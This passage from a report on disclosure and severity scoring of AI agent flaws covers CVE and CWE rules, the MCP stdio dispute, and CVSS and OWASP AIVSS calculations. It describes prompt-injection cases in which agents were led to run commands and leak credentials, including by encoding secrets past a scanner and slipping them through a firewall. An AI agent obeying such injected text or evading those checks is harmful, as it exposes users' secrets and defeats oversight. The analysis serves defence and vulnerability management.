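3. Low-risk uses, such as finding bugs that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these but blocks a large share as a safety margin.
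4. Benign uses, such as debugging, which it does not mean to block.

The programme is clearly meant for prompts that get Fable 5 to produce ransomware. Prompts that make Claude reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it) are out of scope because Anthropic publishes those instructions itself. These classifiers also don't cover ordinary scams or cheating in games, although other classifiers may block some of those requests.

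Anthropic asks for reports of jailbreaks even though it has conceded that making any model fully robust to them is probably impossible. A report can still help a vendor block one technique or decide how urgent it is to do so. This undercuts the argument that vendors should exclude a type of flaw because they can't fix every instance of it.

### A changed summary and a leaked file

These rules reflect a disagreement about what a vulnerability is. One side regards prompt injection as a general weakness of products built on language models, and counts it as a vulnerability only when it breaches the security of a particular product. Several of the vendors with detailed policies used tests of this kind. One accepted an attack only if the model's output was "used to change the state of a victim's account or data".

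Requiring a demonstrated effect before accepting a flaw as a vulnerability has practical advantages. With enough attempts, a finder can get almost any model to obey some hostile text. If each success counted as a vulnerability, every agent would have endlessly many, and counting them would do little to show which agents were dangerous. Engineers can also reproduce a demonstrated effect and perhaps prevent it.

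Critics think vendors use the distinction to avoid responsibility. The Register's *AI vendors' response to security flaws* (2026), an opinion piece, complains that companies urge customers to use AI for security and then describe flaws in their own AI as "expected behavior". At best, it says, the vendor quietly adds a warning to its documentation and leaves customers to handle the risk. The piece concedes that vendors can't really fix some of these flaws, including prompt injection. So its complaint is partly about who has to deal with a known danger, which a patch would not always settle.

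Two attacks on the email assistant show where the positions differ. In the first, a stranger's email makes the assistant write in its summary that Tuesday's meeting is cancelled. In the second, the email makes the assistant send the owner's tax return to the stranger.

Both sides would accept the second attack as a vulnerability, because an outsider has obtained private data and the vendor can prevent a repeat by changing what the harness allows the assistant to send.

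The vendor whose test concerns accounts and data would probably reject the first attack, because the meeting is still in the calendar and only the summary is wrong. But Google's first reason for excluding jailbreaks doesn't apply, since the attacker has interfered with somebody else's session. Security also conventionally includes both secrecy and integrity, which means that outsiders can't tamper with information. If the false sentence gave new bank details for a supplier, the owner might lose more money than she would from the theft of her tax return.

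Vendors can reasonably judge a flaw by its effect, but counting only leaks and altered records is too narrow. A false summary that could lead the user to pay a criminal should also be in scope. An injection that only adds a silly joke probably shouldn't be, but the vendor should still record it because it shows that strangers can control the model's output. The same injected text might leak a file after the vendor gives the assistant another tool.

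Requiring proof of harm can also lead finders to develop attacks. Anthropic acted on Meged's finding about Claude Code's folder restriction only after he had developed a working method of theft.

### Command execution in the Model Context Protocol

A larger dispute of the same kind concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for connecting models to tools. An application can start a tool server on its own computer with a command, then exchange text with it through standard input and output (stdio). Anthropic's software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that developers use to build on MCP, run whatever command the application gives them.

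OX Security found that an application called GPT Researcher let users fill in this command. Anything they entered ran on the server, so an attacker did not need to fool a language model. If the command did not start a tool server, the user got an error message, but only after the command had run, according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*. OX first suspected LangChain, whose software GPT Researcher used, and then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's code.

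OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic replied that the behavior OX reported was an explicit part of how stdio works and that the design "does represent a secure default". LangChain likewise told OX that application developers were responsible for checking untrusted input. OX published its findings on 15 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*.

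Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that anyone who runs a tool server has already allowed it to execute code, and that the application that starts a server already controls it. The SDK is therefore not designed to protect either program from the other, and the policy warns that stdio "is not a sandbox". Under this policy, the stdio code is meant to run commands, and the application has to control who may choose them. The project does accept reports of injection bugs in the SDKs, authentication bypasses and stolen tokens.

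Anthropic also gave OX a different reason, which ITPro quotes, for not considering the problem a valid vulnerability: "it requires explicit user permission for the file change". That makes sense for a coding assistant that asks its user before editing its list of tool servers, but it does not cover a web application where a stranger enters the command without anyone's approval.

### CVE records for products built on MCP

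Disclosure worked better for individual products. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists twelve CVE numbers for products in which OX found the problem, and five more from separate reports by other researchers. The way attackers can supply the command varies by product.

| Product | How the attacker's command got in | CVE record | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A logged-in user entered it in the settings | CVE-2026-30623 | Fixed in version 1.83.7 |
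| DocsGPT | An altered request selected stdio, which the settings page did not offer | CVE-2026-26015 | Patched |
| Upsonic | A permitted program had an option that runs other commands | CVE-2026-30625 | Added a warning |
| Windsurf | A prompt injection changed the assistant's settings file | CVE-2026-30615 | No fix listed |
| Letta | An altered request selected stdio | None | Patched its hosted service |

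OX Security found behaviour similar to Windsurf's in four other coding assistants: Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. Only Windsurf received a CVE number from this research. The other assistants asked the user to approve the change to the settings file at least once, and their vendors did not regard an approved change as a vulnerability, even if the user had no idea what it would do. Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, so one more prompt is a weak basis for distinguishing a vulnerability from expected behaviour. Even the Windsurf attack requires the victim to first copy a prompt from the attacker's website, as OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes.

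Some of OX's larger claims need caution. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* uses the download figure as a measure of the flaw's reach. According to flyingpenguin, the figure combines 73 million downloads of Anthropic's Python SDK with those of projects that depend on it, such as LiteLLM with 57 million, so one installation may be counted twice. An application isn't exposed to this attack if it always starts the same tool server with a command no outsider can change. Abderrahmane Smimite, who checked his own company's MCP server after reading the advisory, considers the technical finding narrower than its headline suggests. OX also sells protection against the problem. OX's best evidence is that it ran commands on six live services with real users.

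### Whether Anthropic should have changed the SDKs

OX proposed two changes. Developers could restrict users to a prepared list of commands. Alternatively, the SDK could run arbitrary commands only if the developer had set an option explicitly named as unsafe. OX claims that fixing the problem at its source would have protected millions of users instantly.

Upsonic and Flowise already had lists of permitted programs, but OX got past both by using options that make a permitted program run something else, much as Meged had done with Git. A list of complete commands, including their options, would be much safer, but Anthropic can't write that list because every developer uses different tool servers.

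The second proposal would make developers notice the danger before they pass strangers' text to the SDK, which may be enough to prevent many accidents. It would not block an attack by itself, since a developer could set the option and pass the text anyway. OX argues that "developers are not security engineers", and the history of SQL injection supports this, since better defaults eventually helped where warnings had not. But some existing applications might stop working until their developers set the option.

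Anthropic is right that each of the twelve CVE records belongs to the product that let an outsider choose the command. LiteLLM, for example, could fix its own flaw without any change to MCP. Anthropic's case for leaving the SDK unchanged is less convincing. When a dozen teams make the same dangerous mistake with the same tool, the tool probably makes the mistake too easy, and the second proposal would have made it harder with little work. Vendors could assign numbers to the vulnerabilities in their products and patch them, but the SDK's flaw was a weakness in the terms of the earlier dispute, so nobody had to accept a report about it.

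According to ITPro, Anthropic updated its security guidance after OX's report to recommend caution with stdio, but kept the responsibility with developers. In May the US National Security Agency warned in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) against treating other MCP risks, such as one agent trusting another's output without checking it, as "isolated problems that can be patched at the interface or endpoint level". It recommended changing the protocol's design as well. The 28 July revision of MCP did change the design, but Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that it moved still more of the work of enforcing security from the protocol to developers.

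## CVE records and security advisories for AI flaws

A vendor can accept a report, pay the finder and fix the flaw without telling its customers. Customers normally learn of a fix from the vendor's advisory and the CVE record, but vendors of AI agents sometimes publish neither.

### Who can assign a number

More than 530 organisations, known as CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can issue CVE numbers, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026). Many are vendors that number flaws in their own products, as curl does, and others are research groups, bounty platforms and national response teams. GitHub alone had published more than 7,000 CVE numbers in 2026 by August.

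The vendor usually has the right of first refusal on assigning a CVE number. A requester must first ask the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) whose scope best fits the flaw. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability. If it is, the Root must have another CNA assign a number within a further 72 hours. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the programme's secretariat, is one of the CNAs of last resort. MITRE (2026) says it typically steps in when a vendor has no CNA of its own, or after a valid dispute over a CNA's decision.

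A vendor has more control while the flaw is secret. If it decides that no vulnerability exists, the finder has to formally dispute the decision. Since August 2026, however, the CVE Program has required every CNA to accept requests without terms that hinder publishing a record. A vendor that takes requests only through a bounty programme with a confidentiality clause would lose its right of first refusal.

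Under the CVE rules, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) should assign a number when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability that is, or soon will be, public. It should also disclose a flaw that could cause significant harm, or that anyone besides the vendor needs to act on or assess for risk. These are recommendations, so a vendor that stays silent about a serious flaw may not have broken any mandatory rule.

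### The CVE Program on AI flaws

Only one of the rules mentions AI. It forbids a CNA from deciding whether to assign a CVE number based solely on the type of technology, so a flaw in an AI agent has to meet the same test as a flaw in a file-compression program. Either flaw must be an exploitable instance of a weakness in a product and harm confidentiality, integrity or availability.

People have found that test hard to apply. In January 2025 the CVE Program (2025) reported that a survey on AI-related assignments had produced "surprisingly mixed results". By October its AI working group had drafted a playbook on when to assign CVE IDs to flaws such as prompt injection. The group told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models. The board discussed the need for precise guidance on how a vulnerability differs from a weakness or an exploit. Vendors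 and finders argue about the same distinction when a report is rejected.

NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and models, argues that CVE records should generally cover applications and frameworks. It sorts proposed records for models into three groups. Some describe bugs in the software around a model, which NVIDIA says should get a CVE ID under that software's name. Others describe tampered models or poisoned data, which NVIDIA would track with supply-chain tools. The rest describe statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data or being fooled by adversarial input, and NVIDIA says this doesn't meet the definition of a vulnerability.

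Assigning a CVE number to a product works well for most data thefts through agents, because the product gave the model both the secrets and a way to send them out. It works less well when the vendor fixes the flaw by retraining the model. Users of OpenAI's Atlas browser could learn from a CVE record that an update resists prompt injection better, but a developer who had built another agent on the older model would get no warning from that record.

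Under the rules, a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not normally count as a vulnerability unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. For example, rewording an email to get it past an email assistant's injection detector does not by itself justify a CVE number, but a harness that compares only the beginning of each web address with its approved list has a specific flaw that does. If a CNA still can't decide after a reasonable effort, the rules recommend assigning a number so that people can identify and discuss the problem.

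### Filling in the record

Some prompt injection flaws fit easily into a CVE record. A flaw in GitLab's code-hosting software let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue. The copy of the record kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency team, lists three ranges of affected versions and the release that ends each one: 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. An administrator can act on that without knowing anything about language models. A flaw in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package for building agents, let a crafted prompt skip the step where a person approves code before it runs. The GCVE database gives the remedy as version 0.8.5 or later.

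Unlike software that customers install themselves, a hosted assistant may have no version number that its users can see. The CVE rules include a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, and a record can use dates to identify what was affected. A vendor could state, for example, that its assistant was vulnerable from 3 March to 20 April. Users couldn't upgrade anything, but they could check what the assistant did between those dates.

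Dates are less helpful if the vendor keeps changing the model behind the same product name. An injection that worked six times in ten in March might work once in a hundred in April and more often again in May. A record can mark a product as affected, unaffected or unknown, but these labels don't show how often an attack works. The vendor could put the rate in the written description, where a person might read it but a scanner would probably ignore it.

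One technique may also work on many vendors' agents. Under the CVE rules, products should get separate numbers unless they share the vulnerable code. This includes products that are vulnerable because of the way they use another product or a specification, as long as a secure way of using it exists. The separate numbers for the applications that OX Security compromised through the Model Context Protocol are consistent with this rule, since an application can use the protocol safely by fixing the command in advance. The same reasoning would give separate numbers to agents that are vulnerable to the same injected text, because a developer can build an agent that withholds secrets from the model. Thirty vulnerable agents could then have thirty records. CNAs should explain how such records are related, but they may do so in prose, so a reader of one could easily miss the others.

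Insecure configurations can also be hard to classify. CNAs should treat insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, but not well-documented changes that an authorised user makes. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues, which let anyone start Claude, did not fit clearly into either category, because each project had formally chosen the setting but many had copied it from Anthropic.

### CWE-1427

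The weakness behind these flaws has a common name, CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". It covers products that put outside text into a prompt without making it harmless. According to the entry's history (MITRE, 2024), Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted it in June 2024, and it also draws on two 2023 proposals about prompt injection. MITRE added it in version 4.16 of the CWE catalogue. The GitLab and Amazon records both carry the label.

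While a CVE record helps an administrator who already has the vulnerable product, a CWE entry can help a developer avoid the mistake, and it doesn't depend on a vendor accepting a report. Cisco, whose staff help lead the CWE working group on AI, argues that engineers who understand a weakness can deal with it before they deploy a model. A buyer could also ask a supplier how its agent handles CWE-1427 before anyone has published an attack on that agent. Researchers can use the shared label to find those thirty separate records.

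The word "neutralization" in the label suggests a more complete remedy than developers can apply to a prompt, because it also appears in the title of the entry for SQL injection, which parameterised queries prevent. The label also gives little information about what the vendor repaired. Amazon's flaw, for example, was a way round an approval step, which is a specific mistake in the harness. The record for CVE-2026-54316, the Claude Code flaw that leaked secrets through a download counter, is more useful to an engineer because it identifies an overly permissive list. A record may include several types of weakness, so a vendor can give both the attack route and the mistake in the harness.

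### Comment and Control

Three vendors fixed or acknowledged agent flaws in 2025 and 2026 without publishing any record. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, found the first flaw himself and confirmed the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. In *Comment and Control*, Guan (2026) named the attack after "command and control", the servers criminals use to direct hijacked computers. The attacker needs no such server because GitHub carries both the instructions and the stolen data.

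Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic product that looks for vulnerabilities in pull requests. The product copied each pull request's title straight into Claude's prompt. In October 2025 Guan reported that a malicious title could make Claude run a command and post the output as a "security finding". Anthropic asked whether he could steal credentials the same way, and he showed that he could (Lyons, 2026, *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*). In November Anthropic paid him $100, raised its severity score for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and updated its documentation. It also blocked the command he had used to list the running programs and their secrets, but Guan pointed out that a different command produces the same information.

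Google's Gemini CLI Action is an AI agent that responds to issues on GitHub. Researchers added a fake "trusted content" section to an issue, which led the agent to post its own access key in a public comment. Google paid the researchers $1,337.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had protected its Copilot agent more carefully. Guan hid instructions in part of an issue that browsers don't display, and a user then had to assign the issue to Copilot. Three safeguards stood between the agent and a theft:

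- GitHub removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell commands, but the program that started those commands still had them, and the agent could read them there.
- A scanner looked for recognisable keys in Copilot's work, but Guan's instructions had the agent encode them first.
- A firewall limited outside connections, but it had to allow GitHub itself, where Copilot uploads its work.

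GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan replied with the list of secrets that Copilot's code was written to filter out, which showed that GitHub had meant to prevent the exposure. GitHub reopened the report and paid him $500 in March 2026. It called the exposure a "previously identified architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict it further.

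When the findings came out on 15 April, none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE number or published an advisory. Guan told Lyons he knew some users had pinned a vulnerable version, meaning they had set their workflows to keep using it. None of the vendors answered her questions.

Anthropic had told Guan that its product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and its documentation says to use it only on trusted pull requests. This is a poor reason to omit an advisory, since customers should be warned about the limitation. Anthropic had rated the flaw critical, and only customers could follow its advice to require approval for outside contributors. Either fact is enough for the CVE rules to recommend disclosure. GitHub replied that it already knew about the limitation, but that doesn't help customers who were unaware of it.

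GitHub's default settings give Anthropic a better defence. By default, GitHub does not give secrets to pull requests from forks, the copies of a repository in which outsiders prepare changes. The title of a stranger's pull request was therefore a risk only to projects whose owners had changed that setting, and the CVE rules advise against assigning numbers to well-documented changes of this kind. But this defence doesn't cover the attacks on Gemini and Copilot, which started from issues.

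The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* attributes the silence to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in agents. The vendors lacked detailed guidance, but the CVE rules already recommended assigning CVE numbers to flaws without a fix and in cases a CNA couldn't decide. Once the findings were public, anyone could have requested numbers, and the right of first refusal would have delayed a Root's decision by only 72 hours.

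Anthropic and Google have since published records for Meged's attacks on their GitHub integrations. Google's came out nine days after Guan's findings. So both companies treat theft through prompt injection as within the scope of the CVE system, at least when they can identify a mistake in the harness.

### What a customer could have done with a record

If a company had pinned an old version of Claude Code Security Review, a CVE record might have led its scanner to flag that version, and its security staff would have had a case to track. They could have upgraded, required approval for outsiders' pull requests, replaced any exposed keys and looked for earlier thefts. An attacker can afterwards change the pull request's title back to something harmless and delete Claude's comment, but Guan found that the stolen keys also appeared in the workflow's log, which few people read.

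Copilot's agent runs on GitHub's computers, so GitHub could repair it for everyone at once and users had no version to upgrade. Guan still advised them to check whether issues they had already assigned to Copilot contained hidden text. Anyone who found some would have needed to replace the tokens, because repairing a hosted agent doesn't make stolen tokens secret again.

A careless record that gave only the version in which Anthropic blocked Guan's command could also have done some harm, because customers might have upgraded and kept reviewing strangers' pull requests. A useful record would have described the configuration that made the theft possible.

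Scanners also miss many flaws that do have CVE records. Expel, a security monitoring company, was tracking 50 CVE records associated with Claude and found that scanners covered only 44% of them. Customers who rely on a scanner would not have been alerted to the rest.

### The National Vulnerability Database since April 2026

On the day Guan published, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that its National Vulnerability Database would stop trying to analyse every CVE record. *NIST Updates NVD Operations to Address Record CVE Growth* (NIST, 2026) reports that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. NIST staff added details to almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind.

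NIST now prioritises certain records, including those for flaws that attackers are known to exploit and flaws in software it defines as critical. It still lists the others, but labels them "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule them for analysis. It moved the backlog of unanalysed records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can email NIST to ask it to analyse a particular record, which it will do as resources allow.

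A new agent tool may well fall outside the priority groups, so the quality of its list of affected products will depend more on whoever issued the CVE number. Other organisations make up for part of the loss. For example, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added its own assessment to the record for Amazon's flaw, rating the technical impact as total but reporting no known exploitation.

NIST has stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) has supplied one. The CNA for an agent flaw is often the vendor, so customers lose an independent opinion on a kind of flaw whose severity people dispute.

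NIST has also stopped reanalysing every modified record and now does so only when it knows of a change that materially affects its analysis. This matters when attackers get round a patch, because the CVE rules let a CNA that learns of an incomplete fix either issue a new number or reuse the old one. If it quietly amends the old record, customers who have already installed the patch may never look at it again. They are more likely to notice a new number, so vendors of agents should normally issue one.

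### The case against more records

The CVE system is already struggling with the volume of reported flaws. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, forecast 50,000 new CVE records for 2026, and Jerry Gamblin of Cisco expected about 70,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). AI is adding to the work by finding bugs in ordinary software. The CVE Program has designed a pilot that would let AI companies assign CVE numbers to the flaws they discover (*Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*). CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik argues that "not all vulnerabilities matter" and that organisations must accept leaving some unpatched, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’*.

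Assigning a CVE number to every successful prompt would make the volume of records much harder to manage. The competition run by Dziemian and colleagues alone produced at least 1,360 successful attacks. That is about eight days of CVE records at the rate Gamblin counted in early 2026, which was 174 a day. Most of the new records would describe wording that the next attacker could change, and they would make it harder to find the few that an administrator could act on.

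The rules already avoid this by counting flaws that engineers can fix independently. Of the 12 exploit routes in the example, four stop working if the agent can no longer open web addresses, so those four need only one CVE number, however many prompts a finder has tried.

The case for issuing fewer CVE records is stronger for hosted services. If the vendor has fixed the service for everyone and customers have nothing to change or check, a record only takes up administrators' time. The CVE Board was already planning a public discussion of such "no-action CVEs" for cloud services in early 2025. A dated notice from the vendor would probably be enough in these cases. But the vendor has to be sure that nobody exploited the flaw before the fix, and with a prompt injection it may be hard to tell theft from the agent's normal work. If customers might need to replace a key or search a log, they need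 the record even after the fix.

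## Severity scores for prompt injection and jailbreaks

Most CVE records include a severity score, and people with too many records to handle at once often start with the highest scores. For agent flaws, that order can be badly wrong. CVSS, the usual scale, leaves out several facts that determine how dangerous a prompt injection is, and two people can score the same flaw very differently.

### How CVSS 3.1 produces a score

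FIRST, the association that maintains CVSS, published version 3.1 in 2019 and version 4.0 in 2023. Both are still in use. Version 3.1 is easier to follow because anyone can work out its base score by hand.

Suppose a company's assistant reads documents that employees share, and one employee hides an instruction in a document. When a colleague asks for a summary, the assistant sends the colleague's confidential files to the attacker and alters other files. To score the flaw, the scorer answers eight questions about it. Each answer has a weight except the one about scope, which instead changes the formula and the weight for the privileges the attacker needs.

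| Metric | Answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | Low: an ordinary employee account | 0.62 |
| User interaction (UI) | Required: the colleague asks for a summary | 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Unchanged: the harm stays within the same system | None |
| Loss of confidentiality (C) | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of integrity (I) | High | 0.56 |
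| Loss of availability (A) | None | 0 |

Scorers write these answers as a vector, AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:R/S:U/C:H/I:H/A:N. The calculation has three steps:

1. Combine the three kinds of loss: 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) = 0.8064. Impact is 6.42 × 0.8064 = 5.18.
2. Multiply the first four weights. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 2.07.
3. Add the two and round up to the next tenth: 5.18 + 2.07 = 7.25, so the score is 7.3.

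CVSS labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 High. If the scorer rates attack complexity as high, the weight for complexity falls to 0.44 and the score falls to 6.4, which is Medium. If the attacker could also make the assistant unavailable, the original score would rise to 8.0.

### What the formula leaves out

No metric records how often an attack works. Attack complexity comes closest, but it has only two values, and the specification reserves "low" for attacks an attacker can expect to repeat successfully. A scorer would presumably choose "low" for an injection that works 90% of the time and "high" for one that works 1% of the time, giving scores of 7.3 and 6.4. An injection that works 30% of the time might get either score. The lower score could also lead people to underestimate an attacker who can keep trying, since even a 1% chance adds up over many attempts.

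The score also barely reflects which other systems the agent can reach. Changing scope to "changed", because the attack also harms a separate system, raises the score from 7.3 to 8.7. But confidentiality and integrity are already rated High, so the score would be 8.7 whether that system handled room bookings or payroll.

The base score also doesn't show whether other versions of the attack remain. Version 3.1 has an optional adjustment for whether a fix is available, which lowers the score by 5% once the vendor releases an official one. The 7.3 would become 7.0 whether the vendor had blocked one of twelve exploit routes or removed every way for the assistant to send data out.

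CVSS 4.0 improves on some of this. It replaces scope with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems. OWASP, a software security non-profit, advises people scoring an agent to count every system that a compromised agent can reach through its tools and other agents. Version 4.0 also distinguishes a user who only does something routine, such as asking for a summary, from one who must take a specific step, such as dismissing a warning. A new metric, attack requirements, records whether success depends on conditions in the target and can cover an attack that needs several attempts.

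That metric still has only two possible answers, so version 4.0 can't record a success rate either. It dropped the adjustment for an official fix and added nothing to account for remaining variants. It also replaced the simple formula with a table. Experts ranked 270 groups of answers by severity, and software looks up the group and adjusts the score within it. This makes it harder for readers to see why changing one answer changed the score.

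### One flaw with scores of 6.0 and 9.1

INCIBE lists two scores for CVE-2026-54316, the Claude Code flaw that leaked secrets through a public download counter: 6.0 (Medium) under CVSS 4.0 and 9.1 (Critical) under version 3. Its entry gives no vectors, but the formula shows how much a score depends on the scorer's assumptions. Each row below changes one assumption from the row above.

| Assumption | CVSS 3.1 score |
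|---|---|
| Anyone can attack over the network, without a user's help, and can read and alter data | 9.1 |
| The attacker can read data but not alter it | 7.5 |
| A user must first give Claude a task | 6.5 |
| Success depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control | 5.3 |

The scores in all four rows are defensible. The record describes only the theft of data, which supports a score of 7.5 or less. But a stolen token may let the attacker change a project's code, and a scorer could count that as a loss of integrity. According to the record, an attacker also had to be able to get untrusted content into Claude's context to exploit the flaw reliably. A stranger can easily do that if a customer uses Claude to sort public issues, so the higher scores suit that customer. The lower scores suit a programmer who uses Claude only on private code, where a stranger may have no way to do it.

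Google's score of 10.0 for the Gemini CLI flaw is easier to explain. CVSS version 3.1 gives a 10.0 only if an attack works over the network with low complexity, no privileges and no help from a user, the harm spreads to another system, and at least two of the three kinds of loss (confidentiality, integrity and availability) are high. If Google used that version, it must have decided that the flaw met all these conditions. That fits a repository where any GitHub user could open an issue and the agent then ran automatically.

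The Gemini CLI flaw was probably worse than the Claude Code flaw, because it let an attacker run code and then change the repository, whereas the Claude Code attack leaked one character per request. The gap between their scores depends on the CVSS version. It is 0.9 points if the Claude Code flaw scores 9.1, and 4.0 points if it scores 6.0. Anthropic's private score of 9.4 for the earlier flaw in Claude Code Security Review is also far above 6.0, although both flaws exposed secrets to strangers on GitHub. Part of that difference is real, since the attacker in the earlier case could have Claude run commands, but part may come from the choice of CVSS version and assumptions.

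Ordinary software has the same problem, as the two scores for the curl password bug showed. An advisory for any flaw should therefore give the CVSS version and vector with the score, so that customers can replace an assumption that doesn't apply to them.

### A study of 56 attacks

*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tests whether existing scales can distinguish between attacks on language models. It uses CVSS and three other systems to score 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, including prompt injections, jailbreaks and attacks that poison a model's training data.

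Three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, each rated every attack in the first round of scoring. The researchers averaged and rounded the ratings and reviewed the models' reasoning. For the numerical scoring systems, they calculated how widely the scores spread around their mean. For CVSS and another system whose answers are categories, they used entropy, which is low when nearly every attack gets the same answer.

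The scores varied little between attacks. Scoring systems with more general questions distinguished between the attacks better than those with fixed, specific answers, such as CVSS. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many existing metrics are inadequate for these attacks and called for new ones designed for language models.

The study is some evidence that the scale is failing, but the similar scores could have other explanations. The attacks may have been about equally severe, or the models may have answered in much the same way for every attack. Averaging three ratings also hides some of the variation. CVSS scores are meant for a vulnerability in a particular product, but many of the 56 attacks were general techniques from research papers, so a scorer has to imagine the product.

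The researchers checked the models by having them score nine older software flaws with published ratings. The models matched every published CVSS answer for seven of the nine. For SSVC, which produces a decision instead of a number, they matched every answer for only one. Mansour Bahar and Wazan describe the scores as closely aligned and attribute the differences mainly to changes since the original assessments. The models may also have matched the CVSS answers partly from memory, because those scores had been online for years before developers trained the models, whereas the 56 attacks had no published scores.

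The CVSS formula is better evidence against CVSS, since anyone can see that it has no input for an attack's success rate. Two new scales, one for agents and one for jailbreaks, try to fill some of the gaps.

### OWASP's scale for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and adds points for what the agent can do. The reasoning is that an agent can multiply the harm from an ordinary flaw, for example by reading a stolen database and emailing the contents to a competitor. Version 0.8, which Resilient Cyber described as current in July 2026, uses two equations:

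uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor total comes from ten features of the agent, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1:

- it acts without human approval;
- it has powerful tools;
- instructions in ordinary language control it;
- it bases its decisions on its surroundings;
- its behaviour varies when the input doesn't;
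- its decisions are hard to trace;
- it has a lasting memory;
- it can change identity or permissions;
- it works with other agents;
- it can modify itself.

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.50 if no exploit is known. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak protection, 0.83 for partial and 0.67 for strong.

One of OWASP's ten worked examples is a prompt injection. Over many conversations, an attacker shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers, without alerting the people who monitor it.

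1. OWASP rates the attack as difficult and its direct effects as minor, so the CVSS 4.0 score is 2.1 (Low).
2. The assistant gets a full point for six features, including its memory and its varying behaviour, and half a point for autonomy. It gets nothing for tools, identity or other agents. The total is 6.5.
3. The uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98.
4. With weak mitigation, the final score is 7.08, which rounds to 7.1 (High).

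More than two-thirds of that score comes from the agent's features. For such cases, OWASP recommends restricting the agent by shortening its memory, limiting its tools or adding human oversight. It warns that a patch without such restrictions "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". The repeated bypasses of Claude Code's patches support this advice.

The 7.1 is open to question. OWASP's instructions reserve the full point for self-modification for agents that can alter their tools, change the order of their steps, or write or run code. OWASP gave the assistant the full point for changing its own goal. Half a point seems more natural and would lower the score to 6.7, which is Medium. The starting score of 2.1 is also doubtful. OWASP marked the attack as needing active user interaction because the attacker must talk to the assistant, but CVSS counts only interaction by people other than the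 attacker. Correcting this would raise the starting score.

**AIVSS has no input for the attack success rate either.** It treats variable behaviour as making a flaw more severe, so an agent that obeys an injection half the time can score higher than an otherwise identical agent that always obeys.

The scale also pushes most flaws towards the top. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, including one Low and three Medium. After the uplift, seven are Critical and three are High. These examples illustrate serious risks and assume weak mitigation, so a company's own flaws should vary more. But a scale that rates nearly everything near the top does little to help people decide what to fix first. CVE-2026-54316, for example, starts at 6.0. If somebody has demonstrated the attack and mitigation is weak, the equations rate it High for any factor total from 2.5 to 7.5.

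The mitigation factor can lower a score below the CVSS score, which OWASP describes as the floor. In another of OWASP's examples, an attacker makes an agent infect internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4 and OWASP's score is 9.9, but strong mitigation would reduce OWASP's score to 6.6. OWASP calls the factor for strong mitigation, 0.67, provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their protections work.

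OWASP also warns users not to average the scores, because the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. The same objection applies to the equations, which add and multiply CVSS scores as though the steps were equal. For now, the list of ten features is probably more useful than the final score, because vendors can use it to identify what they could restrict.

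### Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks

A jailbreak may leak nothing and damage no system, so CVSS has little to measure. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a separate scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), for jailbreaks that get a model to help with cyberattacks. Scorers rate each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have |
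| Breadth | How many different targets or types of attack it works on |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack |
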